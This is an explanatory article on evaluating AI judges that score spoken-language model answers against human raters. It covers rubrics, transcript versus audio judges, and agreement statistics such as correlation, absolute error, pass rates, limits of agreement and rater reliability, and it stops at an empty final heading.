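# Can AI judges replace human raters for scoring the answers of spoken-language models?

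## What is a spoken answer, and who scores it?

A spoken-language model is an AI system that takes speech as input and replies in speech. Examples include the voice mode of a chatbot and many of the automated agents on company support lines. Developers have traditionally had human raters listen to the replies and score how good they are. Because this is slow and expensive, researchers have begun to have other AI models, called AI judges, do the scoring, and to check whether their scores match those of human raters.

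In *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that researchers use the term "spoken language model" both for models that listen to speech and answer in writing and for models that speak. Only models that speak produce spoken answers to rate.

Some of these systems are cascades of three programs. A speech recogniser turns the user's words into text, a text model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads the reply aloud. In an end-to-end system, one model works on the audio directly. Arora and colleagues call the cascade a strong baseline for many tasks, but text leaves out the speaker's emotional state and prosody (the rhythm, stress and melody of speech). Their example is sarcasm, where the tone can show that the speaker means the opposite of the words. A judge that works from text misses the same information.

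### Content, delivery and sound quality

A rater can score at least three things in a spoken answer. Content is what the words convey, including whether the answer is correct, complete and on topic. Delivery is how the model speaks the words, including emotion, pace, emphasis, pronunciation, laughs, sighs and pauses. Sound quality is how clean the audio signal is, and it suffers from problems such as background noise, distortion or sudden changes in volume. An answer can score well on one of these and poorly on another, as when a flawless recording contains a flat, bored reading.

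Studies do not always keep delivery and sound quality separate. *WavAlign* (2026), a paper on training spoken dialogue models, uses a single "acoustic" score that covers intelligibility, fluency, pronunciation, pacing and emotion. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave calls handled by a Salesforce customer-support agent eight separate scores, including ones for pronunciation of names and numbers, natural prosody and audio clarity. So when a study reports that a judge is poor at "acoustics", it helps to check which of these qualities the score covered.

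### How people score an answer

Raters usually work from a rubric, a written description of what each score means, and most rubrics in this field use a scale from 1 to 5. The one in *WavAlign* is fairly typical. In condensed form:

| Score | Content, from the transcript only | Delivery, from the audio only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Correct, complete and well organised | Clear and smooth, with a tone that fits the context |
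| 4 | Mostly correct, with a minor omission or imprecision | Comfortable to listen to, with an occasional awkward moment |
| 3 | Partly correct and usable with caveats | Understandable, but with frequent monotony, mispronunciation or poor pacing |
| 2 | Major errors that would probably mislead the user | Hard to follow, for reasons that include a consistently mismatched tone |
| 1 | Wrong, off-topic or no real answer | Largely unintelligible or very unpleasant to hear |

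Raters ignore the voice when they score content and factual mistakes when they score delivery. If they can't decide between two neighbouring scores, they give the lower one. When several people have rated the same answer, the researchers average their scores and use the mean as the reference for the AI judge.

The wording of a rubric can change scores by itself. *WavAlign* tells raters not to mark an answer down just because the voice sounds synthetic. On the Salesforce scale for prosody, a 5 requires speech that a listener could not tell from a human's, and a recognisably synthetic but acceptable voice gets a 3. The same recording could therefore get a 5 from *WavAlign* raters and a 3 on the Salesforce scale, even if all the raters followed their rubrics correctly.

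Raters need preparation to apply a rubric in the same way. Sayyad and colleagues used three contract raters who had never worked with the product. Each rater first scored the same five calls alone. The three then met with a moderator to discuss their disagreements and agree on how to read the ambiguous parts of the rubric. After that, each rater scored all 209 recordings in a different random order, without seeing the AI judge's scores. Each rater gave every recording eight scores, for a total of 5,016 ratings.

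The team estimates that a trained rater needs 6 to 8 minutes to score a 5-minute call on all eight dimensions. Having three raters each score a weekly batch of 100 calls therefore takes about 35 hours of work in total, which the team compares with an AI bill of a few dollars. Text judges are also faster than people on short answers. The judge chosen in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) took 1.09 seconds per response.

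### Transcript judges and audio judges

A transcript judge is a language model that scores only the text of an answer. The process normally runs as follows:

1. A speech recogniser converts the spoken reply into text.
2. A program assembles a prompt containing the user's question, the transcript, the rubric and the required output format. It may also include a correct answer for reference.
3. The language model returns a score or a verdict, often with a short explanation.
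4. The program extracts the score and stores it.

*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* used Qwen3-8B, a small model anyone can download, as its judge. It matched human grading on 88 of 93 answers. Small changes to the prompt had unexpected effects. For example, telling the judge not to reward verbose answers lowered agreement from 92% to 89%, because it began treating length as evidence of correctness instead of checking the fact.

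Transcribing a spoken answer before scoring it causes two problems. First, even the best speech recognisers make enough mistakes to matter, as Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SageLM*. A judge may then penalise the speaking model for a word it pronounced correctly. A recogniser can also hide a mumble by guessing the word correctly. The second and larger problem is that a transcript leaves out everything except the words. In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked several models to speak with sighs and laughter, and some of them read the word "sigh" out loud. A listener notices this at once, but someone reading the transcript could mistake the word for a stage direction that the model had carried out.

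An audio judge is an audio-language model that receives the recording itself, but the process is otherwise similar. For a task in which models had to say a given sentence in a given style, Chiang and colleagues gave the judge the recording and a written prompt with the sentence, the style instructions and a 1–5 rubric. They instructed the judge to list every style requirement, then check the spoken words against the text. If the words did not match, the judge gave the answer a 1 and skipped the style. Otherwise it went through the requirements one at a time and ended with a score in a fixed format, so that a program could find it. The researchers ran the judge five times on each recording and combined the results. Their four human raters worked from nearly the same instructions, which makes comparing them with the judge fair.

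For whole calls, Sayyad and colleagues gave the judge a stereo file, without transcribing it, with the agent on the left channel and the caller on the right. The judge returned a structured record with a score for each dimension and a written reason.

The two kinds of judge can disagree, as in this invented example. A woman tells a voice assistant, in an unsteady voice, that the family dog died this morning, and asks how to break it to her six-year-old. The assistant says it is very sorry and advises her to say plainly that the dog has died and will not come back, to let the child ask questions, and not to worry if the child sees her cry. The advice is sensible, but the assistant delivers it in the bright, hurried voice of a radio advertisement.

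A transcript judge using the rubric in the table would correctly give this answer a 5 for content. It has no basis for a delivery score, and if its prompt asks for one overall mark, that mark will probably be a 5 too. An audio judge that registers the tone would also give a 5 for content, but perhaps a 2 for delivery, since a consistently mismatched tone is one of the reasons for giving that score. *WavAlign* weights the two scores equally by default when it combines them to choose training examples, and equal weights would lower the overall mark to 3.5. The recording is clean, so a separate score for sound quality would not reveal the problem.

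An audio judge that receives a recording may not register the speaker's tone, and could give the assistant a 5 for delivery simply because the words are kind. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) criticises earlier work for typically assuming that a model with access to the sound can also reason reliably about how someone spoke.

### Single scores, comparisons and pass/fail items

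The examples so far use single-answer scoring, in which the judge sees one answer and gives it a number. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the rules allow it. Both formats come from the evaluation of written answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes their strengths and weaknesses. Single scores may miss a subtle difference between two answers, and they can shift when the judge model changes. Comparisons handle both problems better, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 5 systems make 10 pairs and 20 make 190.

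When comparing two answers, a judge may also favour whichever comes first. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Human comparisons need similar care. In *WavAlign*'s, three annotators judged each of 40 pairs, in random order and without knowing which model had produced which reply, and the majority decided.

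Neither single scores nor pairwise comparisons are always better for judging speech. Chiang and colleagues chose single scores partly because two spoken dialogues can be equally bad, and then even people struggle to choose the better one.

A pass/fail item is a yes-or-no question about an answer. Chiang and colleagues used one for realism, scoring a dialogue 1 if it was likely to be a recording of real humans and 0 if not. They saw no sensible way to define the steps in between, so a 1–5 scale could have led to arbitrary scores. Averaging pass/fail scores over many raters or answers gives the share that passed. This share is different from the "pass rate within a tolerance", which, like correlation, absolute error and signed bias, measures how well the judge matches people.

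### From text judges to audio judges

The first evidence for AI judges came from written answers. Zheng and colleagues compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with thousands of human votes on chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Speech researchers could use the same method to score the content of a spoken answer by transcribing it first. It was unclear whether the method would work on the audio itself, and the first serious attempt went badly.

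*S2S-Arena* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 154 spoken instructions, many of which require a model to recognise the speaker's tone or produce a particular one. People listened to pairs of replies and chose the better one, making about 400 comparisons in all. On a subset that two people judged independently, they agreed 83.7% of the time. The researchers then had two audio models judge pairs of replies. GPT-4o-realtime, whose own replies had ranked first on the benchmark, agreed with people on only 30.2% of comparisons, and Qwen2-Audio on 25.6%. On repeated runs, GPT-4o-realtime was consistent 58.1% of the time and Qwen2-Audio 48.1%. Jiang and colleagues concluded that speech models were not ready to serve as judges.

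With two options and no ties, random guessing would match the human choice about half the time, so poor recognition of tone cannot fully explain these strikingly low numbers. The unusual set-up may have contributed. The researchers had also converted the judge's instructions into speech, so each model had to tell the instructions, the user's request and the two replies apart within one long stretch of audio.

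Chiang and colleagues reopened the question in June 2025 but narrowed it to speaking style. They gave the judges written instructions, so the only audio was the speech being evaluated. One of their two judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. They limited this claim to speaking style and tested only English.

A later version of S2S-Arena reversed the paper's earlier verdict on AI judges. On 432 human comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same reply as people 82.87% of the time, and Jiang and colleagues made it their default evaluator. They still used spoken instructions, although these now spelled out what to check. This is evidence against the spoken prompt being the main cause of the earlier failure. The improvement probably came more from a better model and clearer criteria.

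More recent results are good but uneven. In *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for speech with several speakers and turns, an automated judge's agreement with the most common human verdict ranged from 65.91% to 81.58% across six dimensions, with half credit when only one side chose a tie. *DRAMA-Eval* considers this good enough for comparing systems, but recommends reporting human validation alongside the judge's scores.

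## What do correlation, absolute error, pass rate and signed bias each measure?

The agreement rates in *DRAMA-Eval* measure how often a judge and a person choose the same winner. That works for comparisons but not for scores, where scoring an answer 4 when people gave it 5 is a much smaller mistake than scoring it 1. Studies of judges that give scores therefore report correlation, mean absolute error (MAE), signed bias or a pass rate within a tolerance. A judge can do very well on one of these and badly on another.

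All four measures use the judge's score for each answer, J, and the human mean, H, which is the average of the raters' scores. The judge's error on an answer is J − H, and N is the number of answers.

### Three judges, eight answers

Suppose people have scored eight spoken answers on a 1–5 scale, and three judges then score the same answers:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
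| Human mean | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge C | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Judge A is always exactly one point too low. Judge B gives everything a 4, and could do so without hearing a single answer. Judge C gets two answers right and misses the other six by a point, three times too high and three times too low. The measures come out as follows:

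| Measure | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation (r) | 1 | undefined | 0.79 |
| Rank correlation (ρ) | 1 | undefined | 0.81 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Signed bias | −1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Pass rate within 1 point | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Pass rate within half a point | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Limits of agreement | −1 to −1 | −1.8 to 2.8 | −1.8 to 1.8 |

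### Absolute error and signed bias

The two simplest measures differ only in whether they keep the sign of each error:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |J − H|

Bias = (1/N) Σ (J − H)

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the answers". Judge B's errors are 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, −1 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 8, so the MAE is 8/8 = 1. The signed errors add up to 4, so the bias is 4/8 = +0.5.

MAE is easy to interpret because it gives the average size of a judge's errors in points, but it doesn't show whether those errors follow a correctable pattern. Judges A and B both have an MAE of 1. Adding a point to each of A's scores makes them match the human scores exactly. Subtracting B's bias of half a point turns its 4s into 3.5s, which leaves the MAE at 1 and lowers the pass rate within 1 point from 75% to 50%. Adding or subtracting a constant can't fix B's scores, because B gives the best and the worst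 answer the same score.

Signed bias shows whether a judge is lenient or harsh overall, but errors in opposite directions cancel. Judge C has a bias of zero although its scores differ from the human scores on six of the eight answers. *EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in practice when a text judge scored AI-written descriptions of what people in videos were trying to do. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judge's bias relative to the human scores was only −0.4 points, but its mean absolute error was 9.8.

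The absolute value of the bias is never larger than the MAE, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the bias but not in the MAE. The two are equal only when no errors point in opposite directions, as with Judge A. Scores that are too high contribute (MAE + bias) / 2 to the MAE, and scores that are too low contribute (MAE − bias) / 2.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 written answers from 0 to 100, and two small text judges scored the same answers. LLaMA-3-8B had an MAE of 27.71 and a bias of +23.04, so about 92% of its total error came from scoring too high. Qwen2.5-7B had an MAE of 18.64 and a bias of +9.54, which puts that share at about 76%. For the judge in *EgoIntent* the share was 48%, so its error was split almost evenly between scoring too high and too low. Subtracting a constant from every score would therefore help LLaMA-3-8B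 a good deal but hardly help the *EgoIntent* judge.

### Correlation

Pearson correlation compares how far each score lies from its own average:

r = Σ (J − mean J)(H − mean H) / √( Σ (J − mean J)² × Σ (H − mean H)² )

The correlation, r, is high when the judge scores above its average on the answers that people score above theirs, because the products of the two distances from average, which are summed in the numerator, are then mostly positive. For Judge C, both averages are 3.5. The products add up to 10, the judge's squared distances to 16 and the human ones to 10, so r = 10 / √(16 × 10), or about 0.79.

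In this formula, r doesn't depend on the average or the spread of the judge's scores. Adding a point to every J also adds a point to mean J, so the difference between them stays the same. Doubling every J doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so r doesn't change. So r is 1 whenever the judge's scores lie on a rising straight line against the human scores, even if none of the scores match.

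Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, objected to medical researchers using r to show that a new instrument could replace an old one. In their example, one method records the reading from body-fat calipers and another records half of it. The correlation is perfect, but a doctor could not mix the two sets of numbers. An AI judge can compress a scale in the same way. If it gives 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5 to answers that people scored 2, 3, 4 and 5, r is 1, but the judge's score is a full point too high for the worst answer and half a point too low for the best. Doubling the judge's scores and subtracting 4 would fix both errors, but adding a constant would not.

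When Sayyad and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge of audio clarity, the rank correlation with human scores barely changed (0.25 to 0.20), but the new judge scored 1.52 points below the human mean and its pass rate within 1 point fell from 89.0% to 34.9%. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats a strong straight-line relationship between judge and human scores as a sign that the judge mainly needs rescaling. It discusses fitting a separate line for each metric but warns that this may not close the gap by itself.

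For Judge B, r is undefined. Every score equals the judge's average, so the formula divides zero by zero. Software may report an error, a blank or a zero, and a blank is easy to overlook when you average a column of correlations.

Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) applies the formula for Pearson's r to ranks instead of scores, with tied answers sharing the average of their ranks. It therefore also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose a judge that scores out of 100 gives 10, 11, 12 and 50 to the answers that people scored 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is right, so ρ is 1, but r is only 0.80 because the scores don't lie on a straight line. The order may be all that matters when choosing the best of several answers, but it isn't enough to decide whether an answer is good enough to release. A judge could rank every answer correctly and still score them all on the wrong side of the threshold.

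The judge with the higher correlation often doesn't have the lower absolute error. In *Qwen-Audio-Jev*, Daren Chen, Guoguo Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a large and a small audio model on recordings that people had rated. On language learners' pronunciation accuracy, the small model had the lower mean absolute error (0.157 against 0.216, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1), but the large one had the higher correlation (0.41 against 0.33). On a test of speech intelligibility, the small model had the larger error but the higher correlation. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should report both measures.

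Correlation and absolute error can also rank a single judge's question categories differently. In Tiwari's study, Qwen2.5-7B had its smallest error, 16.39 points, on questions that tested instruction following, but its r there was only 0.154. Its r was highest on factual questions, at 0.678, but its error there was 19.46 points.

### What squared error adds

Mean squared error links these measures. To calculate it, square each error before averaging:

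MSE = (1/N) Σ (J − H)²

Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of 2 points contributes as much as four errors of 1 point. Judge B is 2 points off on two answers, so it does worse than Judge A on this measure even though their MAEs are equal.

The MSE splits exactly into two parts:

MSE = bias² + variance of the errors

This is because each error equals the bias plus a remainder. Its square has three terms: the bias squared, the remainder squared, and twice the bias times the remainder. The bias is the average error, so the remainders average zero and the last term disappears when you average over all the answers. That leaves the bias squared plus the variance of the errors, which is the average squared remainder (dividing by N).

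For Judge A the split is 1 + 0, so all of its error is bias. For Judge B it is 0.25 + 1.25. The 1.25 equals the variance of the human scores, because Judge B gives every answer the same score and so captures none of the differences that people heard. For Judge C the split is 0 + 0.75, so none of its error is bias.

The variance of the errors splits again, and this is where correlation comes in. With SD for standard deviation:

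Variance of the errors = (SD of J − SD of H)² + 2 × SD of J × SD of H × (1 − r)

The first term measures how far the judge's spread differs from the human spread, and the second depends on r. For Judge C the two terms are about 0.09 and 0.66, so most of its squared error comes from imperfect correlation. A judge can therefore be wrong in its level, its spread or which answers it scores higher, and a paper that reports only r covers just the last of these.

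Many papers report the square root of the MSE, called the root-mean-square error, because it is in points rather than squared points. Telecommunications engineers have long had to check automatic predictors of call quality against human listeners. *Methods, metrics and procedures for statistical evaluation, qualification and comparison* (2020), a standard from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists root-mean-square error alongside Pearson correlation and an analysis of how the errors are distributed. It also includes a test for whether two predictors differ in the share of errors below a preset threshold, which amounts to comparing their pass rates.

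### Pass rates and judges that never vary

The pass rate is the share of answers on which the judge comes close enough:

Pass rate within t = (number of answers with |J − H| ≤ t) / N

Pass rate is the easiest of these measures to explain to someone outside the field, and also the easiest to make look good. It depends heavily on the tolerance t. Judge A is always off by exactly 1 point, so its pass rate is 100% when t is 1 point and zero when t is half a point. It would also be zero at 1 point if a study counted only errors strictly below t. All errors beyond the tolerance count equally, so when t is 1 point, an error of 1.1 points is as bad as one of 4.

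How much a pass rate tells you also depends on the length of the scale. On a 1–5 scale, "within 1 point" covers a window 2 points wide, which is half the range. The same window is a fifth of a 0–10 scale and a fiftieth of a 0–100 scale. So a pass rate of 80% within 1 point is much more impressive on the longer scales.

Of the things that affect the pass rate, the spread of the human scores is the hardest to notice. Suppose a judge passes when it scores within 1 point of the human score, and the human scores are spread evenly over 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A judge that always gives a 3 passes on the 2s, 3s and 4s, which is 60% of the time, compared with 52% for a judge that picks scores at random. If half the human scores are 4 and the other half are 5, a judge that always gives a 4 passes every time.

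For this reason, a pass rate means little without the pass rate of the best constant score, which is the constant with the most human scores inside its window. For MAE, the best constant is the median human score, and for squared error it is the mean. In the eight-answer example, no constant gets an MAE below 1 or puts more than 75% of answers within 1 point of the human score. Judge B matches both limits, and Judge C beats them with an MAE of 0.75 and a pass rate of 100%. Judge A ranks every answer correctly but only ties with the best constant on MAE, so the comparison with a constant works best alongside a correlation.

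*Zero-Shot Speech LLMs for Multi-Aspect Evaluation of L2 Speech* (Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the pass rate and the correlation give opposite impressions. The audio model Qwen2-Audio scored 5,000 English sentences read aloud by Mandarin speakers, which experts had already rated from 0 to 10. Its fluency scores matched the human scores exactly for 26.1% of the sentences, were within 1 point for 69.0% and were within 2 points for 89.5%. Yet their correlation with the human scores was 0.053, or practically none.

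The model gave nearly everyone a score between 7 and 9, and so did the experts in most cases. Its average fluency score was 7.55 for speakers whom the experts scored below 7 and 7.59 for the rest. On pronunciation accuracy, 863 recordings had a human score of 6 or lower, and the model scored all of them above 6. The other recordings all had human scores above 6, so a judge that gave every recording an 8 would have been within 2 points of the human score on at least 83% of all recordings. The model was within 2 points on 87.4%. Parikh and colleagues caution that a margin of 2 points either way covers 40% of the scale, but still describe the agreement as reasonable. The comparison with a constant score of 8 suggests that most of the agreement came from the human scores being so similar.

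Running the judge again doesn't reveal this problem, since Judge B would repeat all of its scores exactly. Tiwari had each judge score every answer three times, and LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, even though its correlation with people's scores was only 0.275.

### Why a narrow range of scores lowers r

Similar human scores make a pass rate look better, but they make a correlation look worse. Judge C's first six answers show this, because it is off by exactly 1 point on each of them:

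| Answers included | Human scores | MAE | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 2 to 4 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1–4 | 2 to 3 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 1–2 | 2 only | 1 | undefined |

The judge is no less accurate in the second row than in the first. There is simply less variation among the answers for it to pick up, so the same errors drown out more of it. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If a judge's errors are unrelated to the human scores, there is a formula for it:

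r = SD of H / √( (SD of H)² + (SD of errors)² )

If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.75, its correlation with human scores (r) is 0.80 when the human scores have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.47 when they have a standard deviation of 0.4. Human ratings of voice agents often bunch near the top of the scale, so a low r in this field doesn't necessarily mean that a judge makes large errors.

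Bland and Altman show the same effect with two devices that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Across all 17 people in their sample, r was 0.94, but it was 0.88 for those below 500 litres a minute and 0.90 for those above. They call it absurd to conclude that the devices agree less well within each group than across the whole sample.

This problem also affects evaluations of AI judges. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) used GPT-4o to mark AI models' answers to Japanese school exams. For the Japanese-language questions, its marks had almost no correlation with human marks across the models. The paper attributes this partly to the human marks all being near 25%, and partly to there being only four open-ended questions. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic measures of text quality, describes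 earlier work in which correlations with human judgment were weaker among the best systems and among systems of similar quality. This is a problem for developers, who mostly want to compare a good model with a slightly better one.

Conversely, adding a few terrible answers to a test set widens the range of scores and raises r, even if the judge is no better at telling ordinary answers apart. Two correlations from different test sets are therefore hard to compare unless both papers also give the standard deviation of the human scores.

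### Limits of agreement

Bland and Altman's alternative to correlation was to describe the errors directly:

Limits of agreement = bias ± 1.96 × SD of the errors

About 95% of errors fall between these limits if they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The standard deviation here divides by N − 1, as is usual for a sample. For the two breathing devices, the limits were roughly −80 and +76 litres a minute, which Bland and Altman considered unacceptable for treating patients, despite the correlation of 0.94. The method became common in medicine. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review, found it in 85% of the agreement studies it covered.

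Limits of agreement are useful for evaluating AI judges because they show how far the judge's score for a single answer could be from a human's. If the limits are −1.8 and 1.8 on a five-point scale, an answer the judge scores 3 could have almost any human score from 1 to 5, even if the judge's MAE is 0.75, which sounds good. How large a difference is acceptable depends on the purpose, and Bland and Altman recommend deciding this before collecting the data.

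The limits assume that errors roughly follow a bell curve. Judge C's errors don't, because they are all −1, 0 or 1, so its limits of ±1.8 are too wide. Whole-number scores on a short scale often cause this problem, and counting the errors of each size is a useful check.

The method also assumes that the bias and the spread of the errors are the same for good and bad answers. Judge B breaks this assumption because it scores the worst answers 2 points too high and the best answers 1 point too low. Qwen2-Audio also broke it by overrating poor pronunciation. Bland and Altman suggest plotting each error against the average of the two scores, where this kind of pattern appears as a slope. They advise against plotting the error against either score alone, because the error is calculated from both scores, which tends to produce a slope even when the bias is constant.

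The limits are estimates, and they are imprecise when there are few answers. Each limit has a standard error of about √(3s²/N), where s is the standard deviation of the errors and N is the number of answers. The standard error is 0.57 points for Judge C's eight answers, and it would be 0.11 for 200 answers with the same spread.

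## How closely do human raters agree, and what should a judge be compared with?

When we score a judge by correlation, absolute error or limits of agreement, we treat the mean human rating as correct. But raters disagree with one another, and this limits how closely any judge can match them. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with people 80% of the time, which was a good result only because people agreed with each other about as often.

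A mean can also hide disagreement. In *ORCA* (Sedláček, Barahona and colleagues, 2025), people used a 1-to-5 scale to score AI models' written answers to questions about audio recordings. One answer, which named two of the three brass instruments in a recording, scored 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Another, which tried to explain what was funny about a drum solo, scored 1, 3, 3 and 5. The means are close (3.4 and 3.0), but a judge that gave both answers a 1 would match one of the four raters on the drum-solo answer and none on the brass answer.

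### Intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's α

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters. It is 1 if all raters give each answer the same score, and about 0 if knowing one rater's score doesn't help you predict another's.

The ICC has several versions. The absolute-agreement version counts a difference in strictness between raters as disagreement. If one rater gives four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, Pearson's r is 1 but this ICC is 0.77. An ICC can also describe either a single rater or the average of a panel, and the panel figure is higher because averaging cancels some of the noise. If a paper reports only "ICC = 0.69", that could be the figure for the average of four raters whose single-rater ICC is 0.36.

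Krippendorff's α compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement you would get by shuffling all the scores at random among the answers:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing scores, and it can count a gap of 3 points as worse than a gap of 1. When almost all scores are the same, α can be low even if raters agree on most answers, because the disagreement expected by chance is also very small. For example, if two raters each give nineteen 5s and one 4 to the same 20 answers, but give the 4 to different answers, they agree on 90% of the answers and α is about −0.03.

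Low agreement sometimes points to a faulty test rather than careless raters. Sedláček and colleagues measured an α of 0.76 overall, but their raters had flagged unclear questions, wrong reference answers and other defects. α was only 0.59 on the ratings for the faulty questions and 0.82 on the rest.

### How rater noise lowers a correlation

Suppose each answer has a true score, T, which is the average that an endless supply of raters would give it. One rater's score is then T plus some random noise. Two raters share T but not the noise, so the correlation between them is the share of a rater's variance that comes from T:

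ρ₁ = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of the noise)

A single rater's correlation with the true score is √ρ₁, which is higher than ρ₁ because only the rater's score is noisy.

Now add a judge whose correlation with the true score is c. The rater's noise has nothing to do with the judge's scores, so it adds nothing to the covariance between judge and rater. It does increase the rater's standard deviation, which is in the denominator of the correlation, and this shrinks the result by a factor of √ρ₁:

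Correlation of judge with one rater = c√ρ₁

Averaging the scores of k raters leaves the variance of T alone but divides the variance of the noise by k. The reliability of the average is therefore higher, by an amount that the Spearman–Brown formula gives:

ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

The judge's correlation with the panel mean is c√ρₖ. Take raters who correlate with each other at 0.36, a judge with c = 0.7 and a panel of four. The formula gives ρ₄ = 1.44 / 2.08, or about 0.69, and the possible comparisons come out as follows:

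| Comparison | Formula | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One rater with another | ρ₁ | 0.36 |
| Judge with one rater | c√ρ₁ | 0.42 |
| One rater with the mean of the other three | √(ρ₁ρ₃) | 0.48 |
| Judge with the mean of the same three | c√ρ₃ | 0.55 |
| Judge with the mean of all four | c√ρ₄ | 0.58 |
| One rater with the mean of all four, including their own score | √((1 + 3ρ₁)/4) | 0.72 |
| A perfect judge with the mean of all four | √ρ₄ | 0.83 |

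A paper could report that this judge correlates with people at 0.58 while people correlate with each other at only 0.36. Both numbers are correct, but most of the gap arises because the judge is compared with the raters' average score, while each person is compared with one other person. When the judge is also compared with one rater at a time, its correlation is 0.42, against 0.36 between people.

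The judge's correlation with a single rater exceeds the correlation between two raters whenever c is greater than √ρ₁, which is 0.6 here. This means the judge has to follow the true score more closely than one rater does. If the paper compares the judge with the mean of four raters but compares human raters in pairs, the threshold drops to about 0.43. A judge with c = 0.5 is worse than a single rater, but its correlation with the panel mean would be 0.42, so it would appear to beat the human–human correlation of 0.36.

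Even a judge that really beats one person may not be good enough to replace a panel. With c = 0.7, the judge in the table is as accurate as a panel of about 1.7 raters, the size at which √ρₖ reaches 0.7. A team that now averages three people's scores would get a less accurate score from this judge, if accuracy means correlation with T.

Reversing the calculation gives an estimate of c. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) divides the correlation between machine and rater by the square root of the correlation between two raters. For the judge in the table, that is 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.7. The estimate requires two independent human scores for at least some answers. It becomes unstable when ρ₁ is small, because a small error in ρ₁ changes the result a lot.

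### Eighty raters and the limits of the noise model

Few studies of spoken answers have enough raters to test this model. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) used an archive of 140 English speeches, nearly all by learners, which about 80 trained raters had scored from 0 to 10. For fluency, the reliability of a single rater was 0.371, and two raters correlated at 0.393 on average. The Spearman–Brown formula turns 0.371 into 0.979 for 80 raters, which is the reliability Uehara reports for the panel mean. The model predicts that one rater should correlate with the panel at √(0.371 × 0.979), or 0.60, and the measured average was 0.62.

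Uehara also scored 130 of the learners' speeches automatically, by combining measurements of pauses and speaking speed with a fluency score from a language model that read the transcript. The scores correlated with the panel's at 0.818, which is more than twice the correlation between pairs of raters (0.393) and about a third higher than the correlation between one rater and the panel (0.62). The scorer agreed with the panel better than 81% of the individual raters did. The study did not test an audio judge, so it is useful here mainly for its data on human raters.

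The 0.62 that Uehara calls the "single-human ceiling" is an average, not an upper limit. The median rater reached a correlation of 0.73 and the best reached 0.88, while a perfect scorer could reach at most 0.99. Uto (2026) developed the method for calculating such maximum values in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* The method was designed for essay marking, where it needs only two ratings per essay.

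The gap between the average and the median rater shows that the model's assumption of equally reliable raters was wrong. Some raters were much worse than the rest and pulled the average down, so a judge can beat the average and still be worse than most raters.

The model also relies on raters making independent mistakes. If all the raters mark down a regional accent when they are supposed to score only clarity, the model treats their prejudice as part of the true score. This overstates the accuracy of a judge that shares the prejudice and understates the accuracy of one that doesn't. Raters who discuss individual answers before scoring them cause a similar problem, because their shared opinion looks like reliability. The meeting that Sayyad and colleagues held after five practice calls is less of a concern, because the raters worked alone afterward.

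The formula for the judge holds only if the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters' noise. Training the judge on the same raters' scores for the same answers can violate this condition, because the judge may learn to reproduce the noise in those scores.

Finally, there may not be one true score. The raters of the drum-solo joke may have had different senses of humour, and adding more raters would make the mean more precise but wouldn't reduce the disagreement. In that case the spread of scores is itself a finding, and Sedláček and colleagues trained their judge to predict it along with the mean.

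### Leaving one rater out

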